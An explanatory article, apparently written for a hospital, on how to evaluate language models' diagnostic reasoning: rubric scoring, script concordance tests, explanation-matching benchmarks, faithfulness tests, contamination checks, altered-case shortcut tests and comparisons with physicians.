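> A 58-year-old smoker with high blood pressure has had heavy chest pain for an hour that has spread to his left arm. The most likely diagnosis is an inferior ST-elevation heart attack, because the electrocardiogram shows ST elevation in the inferior leads and his troponin is raised. Aortic dissection, pulmonary embolism and reflux are less likely, in that order.

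A grader could score it as follows.

| Part of R-IDEA | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 3 out of 4 | It gives his risk factors and describes the pain, but omits the sweating and the examination |
| Differential diagnosis | 2 out of 2 | It ranks four diseases and commits to one |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 2 out of 2 | It cites the two strongest findings |
| Alternatives | 0 out of 2 | It names three but gives no evidence for or against them |
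| Total | 7 out of 10 | |

Another grader might give the summary 2 or 4. Either way, the total is at least 6, a threshold that researchers have proposed for high-quality reasoning, even though the answer gives no reason to doubt a dissection. One more sentence about the equal blood pressures, the normal legs and the lack of recent surgery could raise the total to 9. The hospital should therefore report the four parts separately, since a good summary can raise the total enough to hide a failure to consider the alternatives.

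None of R-IDEA's four parts requires the leading diagnosis to be correct. The same write-up would score 7 for the second man, even though he has a dissection and the write-up ranks that below a heart attack. R-IDEA can therefore supplement an accuracy score but not replace it.

Models also reach the threshold easily. When Braitsch and colleagues applied an adapted R-IDEA to reasoning from 17 models in OncoRounds, 91.1% of the scores were 6 or higher. More accurate models still tended to get higher R-IDEA scores, with a correlation of 0.56 across the models, although the paper's abstract describes the scores as "decorrelated" from accuracy.

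### How far a new finding should shift belief

The script concordance test assesses a much smaller piece of reasoning, such as how far recent knee surgery should shift suspicion of a pulmonary embolism on a scale from −2 to +2. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe this skill as interpreting data in ambiguous or uncertain situations.

Experts often disagree about such situations, so the test gives partial credit. In the usual method, the credit for an answer is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose 9 of 15 experts rate the knee surgery +1, 4 rate it +2 and 2 rate it 0. An examinee earns 1 mark for +1, 4/9 (0.44) for +2, 2/9 (0.22) for 0, and nothing for a negative rating.

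Some of the disagreement comes from the scale. Suppose two physicians put the chance of an embolism at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and agree that recent surgery is three times as common in patients with an embolism as in similar patients without one. If the patient had recent surgery, the odds become 3 to 9 and the chance rises to 25%. One physician may score the surgery as +1 and the other as +2, because the labels don't correspond to fixed changes in probability.

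There is some evidence that the test measures expertise in people. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, gave 90 questions to 155 participants and kept the 70 that worked best. Students averaged 51.6, trainee specialists 71.2 and specialists 76.7. Scores on a test of clinical reasoning should rise with expertise, though choosing the best questions after seeing the answers may have exaggerated the rise. The result is weaker evidence about language models, which could lose marks for reasons that don't apply to people.

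In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, McCoy and colleagues gave the test to ten language models. They assembled 750 questions from ten international datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, and scored the models' answers against those of expert panels. They compared the models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 resident physicians and 300 attending physicians (fully trained physicians who supervise residents). The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covers only four models.

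| Model | Score | Version of the study |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% | Published |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% | Published |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8% | Preprint |
| o1-preview | 58.2% | Published |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.5% | Published |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.4% | Preprint |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% | Published |

The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the published study, models trained to reason at length overused the extreme ratings and changed their assessment when new information should have made no difference. This may explain why o1-preview, which usually does better than GPT-4o on medical tests, did worse here.

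These percentages include partial credit, so they are not the share of questions answered correctly. In the knee surgery example, a model that chose +2 would be right about the direction and still earn only 0.44. A low score can therefore mean that a model misread the evidence or that it exaggerated evidence it had read correctly, so the hospital should count ratings in the wrong direction separately. Exaggeration is still dangerous, because a physician who overreacted to equal blood pressures might stop looking for a dissection. The hospital would also need to test current models, because all of these are now old.

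*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a whole differential. Its 194 cases, written from real emergency department notes, contain 787 rating steps. At each step the model receives a new finding and rates its effect on three to five diagnoses. The score is a weighted kappa in which confusing +2 with −2 counts four times as much as confusing +2 with +1, so getting the direction of an effect wrong lowers the score more than slightly exaggerating it.

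The reference ratings are less reliable than the scoring. Two emergency physicians rated each step and a third settled their disagreements, but the first two gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. Scoring against a large panel reflects such disagreement as partial credit, whereas a single agreed rating hides it. A model that differs from the reference by one point may match the rating one of the physicians originally gave.

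### Comparing an explanation with an expert's

Script concordance questions supply the hypothesis and the new finding, so they can't test whether a model would have thought of either. A benchmark can grade the content of a full explanation by comparing it with an expert's. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does this with MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions selected from ten public datasets. The questions cover diagnosis along with subjects such as pharmacology and ethics. Two physicians wrote out the reasoning for each question in steps, and a third resolved any disagreement.

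A model judge reads the tested model's whole explanation and decides, for one expert step at a time, whether the explanation supports it. The score is:

reasoning score = expert steps supported / all expert steps

Suppose the expert has four steps for the man with chest pain:

1. The character of the pain suggests a heart attack.
2. The ST elevation suggests a blocked coronary artery.
3. The affected leads place the damage on the underside of the heart.
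4. The equal blood pressures make a dissection less likely.

An explanation that covers the first three of the expert's four steps scores 0.75. A model could reasonably argue against a dissection because the pain feels like a weight rather than a tear, but a strict judge would still withhold the fourth mark. Adding a false step would not lower the score, because the formula counts only the expert's steps. In one case, the judge gave credit for a line of reasoning that the model had considered and rejected.

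The judge agreed much more closely with the experts when it had the expert steps. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the tested model, compared with 0.01 to 0.27 without the steps. Without them, the judge also scored every model between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. Grading took about 52 minutes with GPT-4o-mini and about 62 hours with the experts.

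Zhou and colleagues describe the experts' grading in two ways, and how much the high correlation proves depends on which description is accurate. In one, the experts counted the steps they themselves considered necessary. In the other, they checked whether the steps already written for the benchmark were present. If they did the second, the judge and the experts used the same checklist, so their agreement is no evidence that the checklist was fair to other ways of reaching the diagnosis.

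Reasoning scores and accuracy ranked the models very differently. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69.2%. MedGemma 27B had the best reasoning score, 0.76 from the experts, but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues attribute such gaps to correct answers with flawed reasoning and wrong answers with partly valid reasoning, and they found examples of both. The scoring may also have contributed. A long explanation is more likely to cover each of the experts' steps, and OpenAI doesn't release o3's full reasoning, so the graders could assess only the explanation it gave with its answer.

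### Tracing each mark to its evidence

An expert's step can be wrong or out of date, and a reader may have no way to tell where it came from. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Med Evidence Bench, which has 1,536 items, about a third of them on diagnosis, and 6,411 marking criteria. Each criterion describes one thing a response should contain or avoid. Every criterion that contains a medical claim links to the passage that supports it in a guideline, textbook or similar source. When a guideline changes, the builders can find all the criteria that depend on it.

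Ten models scored 0.975 to 0.997 out of 1 on multiple-choice questions about guidelines, 0.292 to 0.658 on short scenarios that stated the clinical question, and 0.182 to 0.447 on full laboratory reports that left the model to find the problem. These three levels differ in format and marking as well as difficulty, so the drop in scores can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

The criteria for the laboratory reports follow six stages. The examples below involve a hypothetical patient with fatty liver disease who may have liver scarring.

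| Stage | Example | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the relevant information | Notice the abnormal liver enzymes | 0.770 |
| Calculate | Work out a scarring score from age and blood results | 0.392 |
| Match the evidence | State the guideline's rule and name the guideline | 0.165 |
| Apply the evidence | Place the patient in the right risk group | 0.366 |
| Recommend | Propose a suitable next test | 0.160 |
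| Avoid critical errors | Leave the reported values unchanged | 0.955 |

The low score for matching evidence is partly due to the prompts, which asked the models to interpret the case but not to name a source. The criteria required a source, usually a Chinese one. A model could use the correct rule without naming its source, and all ten models scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it. Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement because a named source lets a clinician check the claim, which is also a good reason to ask for sources in the prompt.

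A response based on equivalent international guidance might also have earned no credit. Longer responses tended to score higher. When the researchers told two models to write briefly or in detail, scores rose by about 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters. Some of that gain may come from useful detail, but the effect of length makes it harder to trust a comparison between a terse model and a wordy one.

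### Reasoning graphs without a reference

Patel's Clinical Reasoning Graphs do not require a reference explanation. Five models each explained 50 CPCs under three prompts, producing 750 explanations. GPT-5.4 converted each explanation into a graph of findings, diagnoses and other elements, with links such as "supports" and "argues against", much like the triples in CPC-Bench. The graphs averaged about 59 links. Patel, a physician, checked 30 graphs against the explanations and judged 98.4% of the links correct.

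Patel used the graphs to test whether a model reasons in similar ways about similar cases, as physicians with illness scripts are thought to do, and describes the result as "competence without consistency". On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, graphs from the same clinical group averaged 0.475 and graphs from different groups 0.472. Two graphs made from the same explanation scored 0.825, so the measure could detect a close match. Similarity between models was also almost the same whether both had the right diagnosis (0.488) or both were wrong (0.484). The graphs don't show whether an argument is medically sound.

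This is weaker evidence of inconsistent reasoning than the phrase suggests. About 89% of the similarity score came from the general shape of the graphs, and about 0.3% came from shared findings and diagnoses. On clinical content alone, similar cases overlapped slightly more than dissimilar ones, but both overlaps were close to zero and the content measure was unreliable. Many of the groups are also broad. Two patients with lung disease may have different illnesses and few findings in common, so even a consistent physician might explain them differently. Without graphs from physicians on the same cases, we can't tell how much consistency to expect.

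### Giving credit for another valid route

The methods differ most in what they count as a step and how they score a reasonable line of reasoning that the expert didn't write down.

| Method | What counts as a step | A valid route missing from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| MedThink-Bench | One step in an expert's explanation | Earns nothing, and loses marks for any expert steps it bypasses |
| Med Evidence Bench | One criterion, with a source for any medical claim | Earns marks only where it meets a listed criterion |
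| Clinical Reasoning Graphs | One link, such as a finding that supports a diagnosis | Appears in the graph, but receives no mark for being right or wrong |

DiagTrace has a similar weakness because it penalizes a model for finding a quicker order of investigation. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, would credit any clinically valid route that covers the same necessary decisions or offers a defensible equivalent. They haven't yet tested whether graders can apply this rule consistently.

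The hospital can make the rule easier to apply by basing its criteria on decisions. For example, an argument from either the blood pressures or the character of the pain can meet the criterion "gives a sound reason to doubt a dissection", but only the blood pressure argument can meet "mentions equal blood pressures". A physician should also review a sample of the steps that match no criterion. Some will be valid reasoning to add to the marking scheme, and every model must then be regraded. Others will be errors that a coverage score would have missed.

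### Whether the explanation is true of the model

The main objection to all these methods is that they grade text, which may not reflect what produced the answer. Suppose the chest pain case accidentally includes the word "catheter", and this leads the model to answer "heart attack". The model could still write a flawless paragraph about the electrocardiogram, which R-IDEA and MedThink-Bench would both score highly.

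There is evidence that a model's answer does not always depend on its written reasoning. Patel cites work by Basu and Chakraborty, who found that removing individual steps from a model's reasoning often left its answer unchanged. Jiang and colleagues cite Zeng and colleagues, whose experiments showed that models often failed to predict how a change to the prompt would affect their own output.

One reply is that a clinician must check the written reasoning wherever it came from. The physician treating the man can look at the electrocardiogram, compare the blood pressures and decide whether they support the diagnosis. Physicians check a colleague's note the same way, and that note may also be a tidy account written after the decision. An explanation that sets out the evidence makes errors easier to find, even if the model reached its answer another way.

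This is a good reply when a physician will check each answer before acting on it. It doesn't help with influences the explanation leaves out, because the physician has no reason to suspect that the word "catheter" mattered. It also gives little assurance about future patients, because if the model depended on that word, it may fail on the next record without it and write an equally convincing explanation.

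A benchmark therefore has to distinguish whether an explanation is medically sound from whether it is faithful to the model. A sound explanation has correct facts and reasonable inferences, and addresses the important alternatives. Physicians can judge this by reading it. An explanation is faithful if the evidence it cites actually influenced the answer. The "catheter" example shows that a sound explanation can be unfaithful. A faithful explanation can also be unsound, for example when it cites only the patient's smoking as grounds for diagnosing a heart attack and the model did base the diagnosis on that alone.

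Testing the second claim requires an experiment. Jiang and colleagues recommend changing the clinical evidence or the written reasoning and observing how the output responds. For the chest pain case, the hospital could ask the model for the probability of each diagnosis, then run the case again with a normal electrocardiogram and everything else unchanged. If the model relied on the ST elevation as much as its explanation indicated, the probability it gives for a heart attack should fall clearly.

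With the ST elevation removed from the case, the model may still put a heart attack first because the raised troponin also supports it, so an unchanged first choice doesn't prove the explanation false. Running the original case several times shows how much the probabilities vary by chance. If they vary by about 2 percentage points and the removal lowers the probability of a heart attack from 90% to 60%, the ST elevation clearly influenced the answer. If the probability falls only to 89%, the explanation probably overstated the finding's importance. The hospital should also change something the explanation never mentions, such as a stray word about treatment, to look for influences the model left out.

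Mehandru and colleagues use a simpler check that needs no altered cases. They compare a model's ratings of new findings with its ranking of the diagnoses. If a model rates a finding +2 for dissection and then moves dissection down its list, the rating and ranking are inconsistent, unless the finding favoured another disease even more. Consistent ratings and rankings could still misrepresent what drove the answer.

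## Checking for memorised cases and shortcuts

Altering cases can test a benchmark score as well as an explanation. A model may name the right disease because the case was in its training data, or because it has learned a shortcut, such as a link between a familiar set of options and one answer. Grading can't detect either problem, because the answer is correct. A tester has to change the cases and see how the score changes.

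### Cases from before and after the training cut-off

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's cases or answers in a model's training data. Developers rarely release that data, so outsiders usually test for contamination by comparing the model's accuracy on cases from before and after its training cut-off, the date on which its training data ends. Cases that first appeared after the cut-off can't be in the data, so if memorisation is raising the score, accuracy should be lower on those cases.

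Nori and colleagues built such a split into SDBench. They set aside the 56 most recent of its 304 CPCs, from 2024 and 2025, mostly published after the cut-offs of the models they tested. The AI systems tended to do better on these 56 cases than on the full set. The team did not test anything on them until it had finished designing its methods, so it could not have tuned MAI-DxO to those cases.

This makes a large effect from memorisation unlikely, but 56 cases are too few to rule out a small one. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. The newer cases may also have been easier, which would hide a drop in accuracy.

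A drop on newer cases is just as hard to interpret. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from online medical forums, choosing those a physician has already replied to. It compares 38 models' scores on all 2,756 cases with their scores on cases posted after each model's cut-off. Scores fell for 32 of the models, by at most 3.99 points, which the paper treats as a sign of widespread contamination. But the models answered many of the same recent cases, so if those cases were harder, most models would have scored lower even without having memorised anything.

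Outdated knowledge could also explain a lower score on recent cases. Yan and colleagues tested this by letting six models look up medical information for cases from January 2026. GLM-4.5 had scored 22.5% on the full set and 16.2% on the January cases, and with lookup its January score rose to 20.5%. GPT-5.2 hardly changed, going from 36.8% to 37.2%. The researchers report no similar run on older cases, where lookup might have helped just as much, so the improvement doesn't prove that GLM-4.5's knowledge was out of date.

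Testing a second model with a later training cut-off can help separate the effect of memorisation from that of case difficulty. In an invented example, model A's training data ends in December 2024 and model B's ends in December 2025.

| | Cases from 2024 | Cases from 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| Model B | 84% | 82% | −2 points |

Both models could have seen the 2024 cases, but only B could have seen the 2025 ones. Harder cases should have lowered both models' scores by about the same amount, so difficulty probably explains only about 2 of the 10 points A lost. The other 8 could come from memory or from medical knowledge that was new in 2025. A physician can mark the cases that depend on new knowledge, and the tester can repeat the comparison without them.

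### Asking the model to complete a case

A more direct test is to give the model the first half of a published case and ask it to continue word for word. If it supplies the exact dates and laboratory values from the missing half, it has almost certainly seen the text. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the case, because it may have learned the diagnosis without being able to recite the text.

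Nananukul and Kejriwal devised a version of this test for exam questions. They showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the question, and a model judge decided whether it matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 26.8% of the questions, and the weakest model rebuilt 9.3%. On average, the models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they had rebuilt than on the others. The gap was 14.5 points when the models had to write the answer.

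A model can also rebuild a question by inference. If all four answer options are diseases of the adrenal gland, the question is probably about that gland, and a knowledgeable model might guess the rest. The models that rebuilt the most questions also tended to be the most accurate (a correlation of 0.87), which is consistent with either memorisation or inference. Easy questions may also be easier to rebuild.

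Even if memory caused the whole 7.4-point gap, it would add less than 2 points (a quarter of 7.4) to the total score of a model that rebuilt a quarter of the questions. The effect could be larger, because a model may remember an answer without being able to rebuild the question. Still, every model gave most of its correct answers to questions it couldn't rebuild.

### Private cases, renewed cases and web search

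The best protection against memorisation is to use cases that no developer could have collected. Most of the hospital cases that Wang and colleagues used in their Bones and Joints benchmark were unpublished. But outsiders can't check the reference diagnoses of private cases. Testing a commercial model also sends the cases to the company that runs it, so the hospital should have a contract that forbids the company from training on them.

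Another approach is to replace the cases before they spread into training data. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) renew *LiveClin* twice a year with cases from recent reports, and it now has 6,605 questions based on 1,407 reports. A new edition may be harder than the last, so a model's scores on two editions aren't directly comparable. *LiveClin* also includes scores for physicians, who did better than most of the models. If similar physicians took every edition, their scores would show whether the difficulty had changed.

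A model with web search can look up any published case, even one too recent to have been in its training data. Nori and colleagues barred their physicians from using search engines because the NEJM cases are online. The forum cases in LiveMedBench carry the same risk, since the physician's reply may be on the same page as the patient's question.

The simplest solution is to turn search off. If the hospital's claim is about a model that uses search, the hospital needs unpublished cases. If it can't get them, it can block the sites that published the cases and check a log of every page the model opened, because other sites may have copies or summaries.

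### Tests for shortcuts

A model that has never seen a case may still diagnose it correctly without using the patient's findings. The table lists five changes to the chest pain case that should show whether the model relies on the findings. A result that suggests a shortcut can also have another cause.

| Change | Example | Expected response | Other reasons for an unexpected response |
|---|---|---|---|
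| Replace the correct option | "Heart attack" becomes "none of the other answers" | Chooses the new option | Another option is now defensible |
| Remove decisive findings | Leave out the electrocardiogram and troponin | Becomes less certain or asks for the tests | The other findings still favour a heart attack |
| Reorder the options | "Heart attack" moves from B to D | Same diagnosis | The model's answers vary from run to run |
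| Reword the case | "Heavy chest pain" becomes "a weight on my chest" | Same diagnosis | The new words change the meaning |
| Add an irrelevant detail | The man's daughter has hay fever | Same diagnosis | The detail is relevant after all |

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the questions, and the researchers kept the 68 in which the new option was correct. Every model did worse on the altered versions.

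| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

A model that had worked out the answer should detect that it was missing from the options, so the drops suggest that the models often picked the most familiar option instead. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops.

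But altering the questions also changes the task. To get the original question right, a model only has to rank the correct option above the others. To choose "None of the other answers", it has to rule out every other option, which is difficult if the question asks for the best next step and a reasonable second choice remains. A model may also have learned that this option is rarely correct in exams.

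### Microsoft's image tests

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports stress tests run at Microsoft on questions that pair a short case with a medical image. When the images were removed, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 questions from *NEJM*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 questions from *JAMA*. The small drop on the *JAMA* questions means that a high score on them is poor evidence of skill at reading images. It doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, because the text of many of these questions may be enough to answer them.

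For a stricter test, the team selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing would score 20%. The table shows how GPT-5 did as the team changed the answer options.

| Options | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Reordered | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| One wrong option replaced with "Unknown" | 71.7% | 42.9% |
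| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5 scored almost twice what guessing would, although the text was often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Its score fell to 20% when the team replaced all the wrong options, so the original options were probably helping it. GPT-5 may have memorised the questions and recognised them by their options. Alternatively, examiners may choose wrong options that resemble the right one, so that the disease most like the others is often correct.

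Without the image, GPT-5's score rose by about 5 points when "Unknown" replaced a wrong option. A guesser who ruled out "Unknown" would gain the same amount, because they would be choosing among four options instead of five. GPT-5 therefore seems to have eliminated "Unknown", even though it was the honest answer. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer, which is safer than guessing.

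The effect of reordering is less certain. After reordering, GPT-5 answered 10 fewer questions correctly without the image and 8 more with it. Gu and colleagues say the gain may be due to chance, and the same could be true of the loss.

### Repeats on current models

Newer models are much less sensitive to the order of the options. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, shuffled the options in 100 MedQA questions. Claude Opus 4.8 got 92 right before and after the shuffle, although one answer went from right to wrong and another from wrong to right. GPT-5.5's score rose from 94 to 98. Testers should count how many answers change in each direction as well as the total score, because gains and losses can cancel out.

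Some medical models still depend heavily on the order of the answer options. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports that shuffling the options in an Indian exam collection changed 59.1% of answers. In one anatomy question, the correct answer moved from B to A, but the model kept choosing B.

Replacing the correct option still causes errors. Afrasyab repeated that test and added another, in which the models saw only the final line of each question and its options, including one that said there wasn't enough information. The table shows how often each model chose a specific answer when it should have chosen "not enough information".

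| Model | Correct option missing | Patient's case missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6% | 15% |

The models would probably do worse without the prompt's hint that the answer might not be listed or that there might be too little information. But the clinician in the study by Bedi and colleagues confirmed only 68 of 100 altered questions. If a similar share of these questions were faulty, some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable. The older models were wrong on 16% to 57% of their altered questions, so the weakness has probably shrunk, although the questions and prompts were different.

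Rewording a case or adding contradictions can also worsen a model's performance. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. Emotional wording lowered GPT-5's score on the study's own index from 6.53 to 3.98. In five of 40 cases with added contradictions, GPT-5 reversed a correct judgement while the other three models stayed correct.

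Cases with an added contradiction need their own scoring rule, because sticking to the original diagnosis isn't always the best response. In one MedBench v5 example, a patient's hepatitis tests are negative, but an added sentence says one was positive. The model should point out the conflict and recommend another test. Ding and colleagues found that such disruptions mainly affected how well leading models spotted contradictions and updated their diagnoses. The models' evidence for their final answers could still look sound, so a grader who read only that evidence might miss the problem.

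Wang and colleagues created a more obvious conflict by pairing the history of a knee injury with a scan of a shoulder. A model failed if, for example, it ignored the scan and diagnosed a torn knee ligament. They found that models often followed the text even when the image contradicted it.

### Changing one finding so that the diagnosis changes

Tests that reorder or reword a case check whether the model's answer stays the same, so a model that answered "heart attack" to every case would pass them. A complementary test changes one finding so that a different diagnosis becomes correct, then checks whether the model switches to that diagnosis.

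Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, leaving the text and options unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a text version in which a language model changes the question as little as possible to make a different option the only correct one, while leaving the options unchanged. A physician should check each rewritten case, because the model may leave in a finding that supports the original diagnosis.

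How often GPT-5 got both versions of a question right can't be calculated from its two averages. The figure could be anywhere from 35% to 52%, so a tester should record the result for each pair.

For example, the hospital could write two versions of a chest pain case with the same symptoms, ST elevation and raised troponin. In the original, an ultrasound shows a normal aorta, and the reference diagnosis is a heart attack caused by a clot in a coronary artery. In the changed version, the ultrasound shows a flap of tissue moving inside the aorta, and the reference diagnosis is an aortic dissection that has blocked the coronary artery. The hospital has to ask the model for the underlying cause, because the patient is having a heart attack in both versions.

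This table gives invented results for two models on 100 such pairs.

| Original case | Changed case | Likely explanation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The answer followed the finding | 70 | 35 |
| Right | Wrong | The model ignored or misread the new finding | 10 | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | It favours the second diagnosis regardless of the finding | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | It can't diagnose this kind of case | 15 | 15 |

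Both models score 80% on the original cases, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally. On the changed cases, A scores 75% and B only 40%. The hospital should then read B's answers to the changed cases in the 45 pairs where B got only the original right. If most repeat the original diagnosis, B is probably relying on memory or on which disease is more common. If they name a variety of other diseases, the change affected B's answers, but B couldn't work out the new diagnosis.

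If a model gets both versions right, that proves only that the changed finding affected its answer. A model could link the word "flap" to dissection and ignore everything else, so the hospital should change different findings in different pairs. It should also add a third version that changes an irrelevant detail, such as the man's occupation, and run every version several times. If the diagnosis changes with his occupation, the model is unstable, and some of its apparent successes may be luck.

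### Giving the altered cases to physicians

People get altered questions wrong too. A student who has practised on thousands of exam questions may hesitate to choose "none of the other answers", and anyone can get an ambiguous question wrong. A lower score on altered questions is therefore evidence of a model's weakness only if those questions are still fair.

Automatic changes often produce unfair questions. In another part of the study, Afrasyab, a physician, deleted the second half of the last message in a set of health conversations to test whether models would notice the missing information, then checked 33 of the shortened conversations. The cut fell in the middle of a word in 24 of them, 14 were still answerable, and 7 were requests for rewriting or administrative help. A model that answered those requests confidently may have done nothing wrong.

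Removing the case from 200 Indian exam questions caused a similar problem. The four models gave a specific answer 86% to 92% of the time. These questions are short, and many can be answered from the final line alone, so the high rate is not necessarily a sign of severe overconfidence.

Settling the matter requires testing people on the same altered questions. Bedi and colleagues had no human participants, and the clinicians in the studies by Gu and colleagues and by Afrasyab only reviewed questions or graded responses, so none of these studies shows how physicians would score.

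The hospital can randomly assign each physician either the original or the altered version of each case. No physician should see both, because one who remembers the first version will look for the difference. Suppose physicians score 85% on the original cases and 77% on the altered ones, while a model scores 90% and 70%. Physicians lose 8 points and the model loses 20, so about 12 points of the model's drop are probably due to a weakness that physicians don't share.

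If physicians also lost 20 points, their explanations would help identify the cause. If they said that two answers were defensible, the hospital should repair or discard the case. If they diagnosed a heart attack from the first few lines and overlooked the flap, they took the same shortcut as the model. The model would then be no worse than the physicians on this test, but both would have missed a dissection.

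## Comparing models with physicians and stating the uncertainty

Physicians' results help readers interpret a model's ordinary score, as well as any drop in its score on altered cases. A model that correctly diagnoses 80% of a benchmark's cases is impressive if experienced physicians diagnose 40%, and much less so if they diagnose 95%. But a physician's score depends on the test conditions, just as a model's does. It also tends to have a wider margin of error, because physicians answer far fewer cases than models do.

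### The physicians who took SDBench

The best-known example is SDBench, in which the tested model requests findings from a simulator called the Gatekeeper. For the 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the US and the UK with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians typed questions and test orders to the same Gatekeeper as the models. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests per case, and they got 19.9% of the diagnoses right. The best physician scored 41%, below GPT-4o.

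Several conditions of the test could have affected the size of the gap.

| Condition | In the 2025 preprint | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 17 primary care physicians and four hospital generalists | Lowers the human score, because many of these patients would normally see a specialist |
| Cases | The 56 newest for physicians, all 304 for the models' main scores | Slightly understates the models' lead, because they tended to do better on the 56 |
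| References | No search engines, language models or other outside help | Lowers the human score |
| Time and incentives | No time limit, but a request to finish as many cases as possible | May have encouraged haste |
| Interface | Typed chat, the same as for the models | Equal on paper, but physicians normally see and hear the patient |

The ban on searching kept physicians from finding the published cases, but it also makes their 19.9% score a poor estimate of how they perform at work, where they look things up and ask colleagues.

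Whether generalists are the right comparison depends on the claim. Nori and colleagues ask whether a model should compete with one physician or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. A lone generalist is a reasonable comparison for a remote clinic that has no specialists to refer patients to. For the hospital's chest pain test, the comparison should be emergency physicians, who decide every day whether these patients need a scan.

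Even the case information can differ between models and clinicians. NEJM Journal Watch describes a Google study of more than 300 CPCs in which the company's medical model, AMIE, received only the history of the illness, while the clinicians also received test results. AMIE still listed the correct diagnosis more often than clinicians working without assistance. The extra information should have helped the clinicians, so it can't explain AMIE's lead, but it means the size of the lead doesn't reflect skill alone.

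### What changed when physicians could use references

In the 2026 *Science* version of SDBench, some physicians had reference material. EconoTimes gives these results for individual physicians and MAI-DxO, Microsoft's simulated panel, on the NEJM and emergency cases:

| Cases | Physicians | MAI-DxO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases, physicians without references | 22% | 83% | 61 points |
| NEJM cases, physicians with textbooks and online references | 36% | 83% | 47 points |
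| Emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 33 points |

Physicians with references scored 14 points higher than those without, a larger gain than the panel added to GPT-5's score. For most claims about practice, it is fairer to compare models with physicians who can use references. A tester who allows online references should log the pages physicians open, just as they should for a model with web search.

Headlines depend heavily on the choice of comparison. The preprint's abstract describes MAI-DxO as four times as accurate as physicians, whereas Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes it as more than twice as accurate. The system scored about the same in both years (80% for the version in the abstract, then 83%), and the ratio fell mostly because physicians were allowed to look things up. On the emergency cases, the ratio is 1.7. Ratios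 also become very large when physicians solve few cases, so a report should always give both scores.

The smaller gap on emergency cases is probably a better guide to ordinary hospital work, although those cases were also simulated. EconoTimes notes that the study did not include specialist teams. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and physicians will evaluate them independently.

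Cost also complicates the comparison. In the preprint, Nori and colleagues estimated that the physicians spent $2,963 per case. The version of MAI-DxO with a budget spent less than the physicians and was more accurate, but the most accurate version, the ensemble, spent more than twice as much as they did. According to DoNews's figures, the version that scored 83% in the *Science* paper also spent more than the physicians in the preprint. Anyone claiming that the system is cheaper and more accurate than physicians should therefore quote the accuracy of the version with a budget.

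### How wide the margins are

A benchmark's cases are a sample, and another sample of similar cases would give a somewhat different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. For a score p on n independent cases, the usual approximation is:

interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

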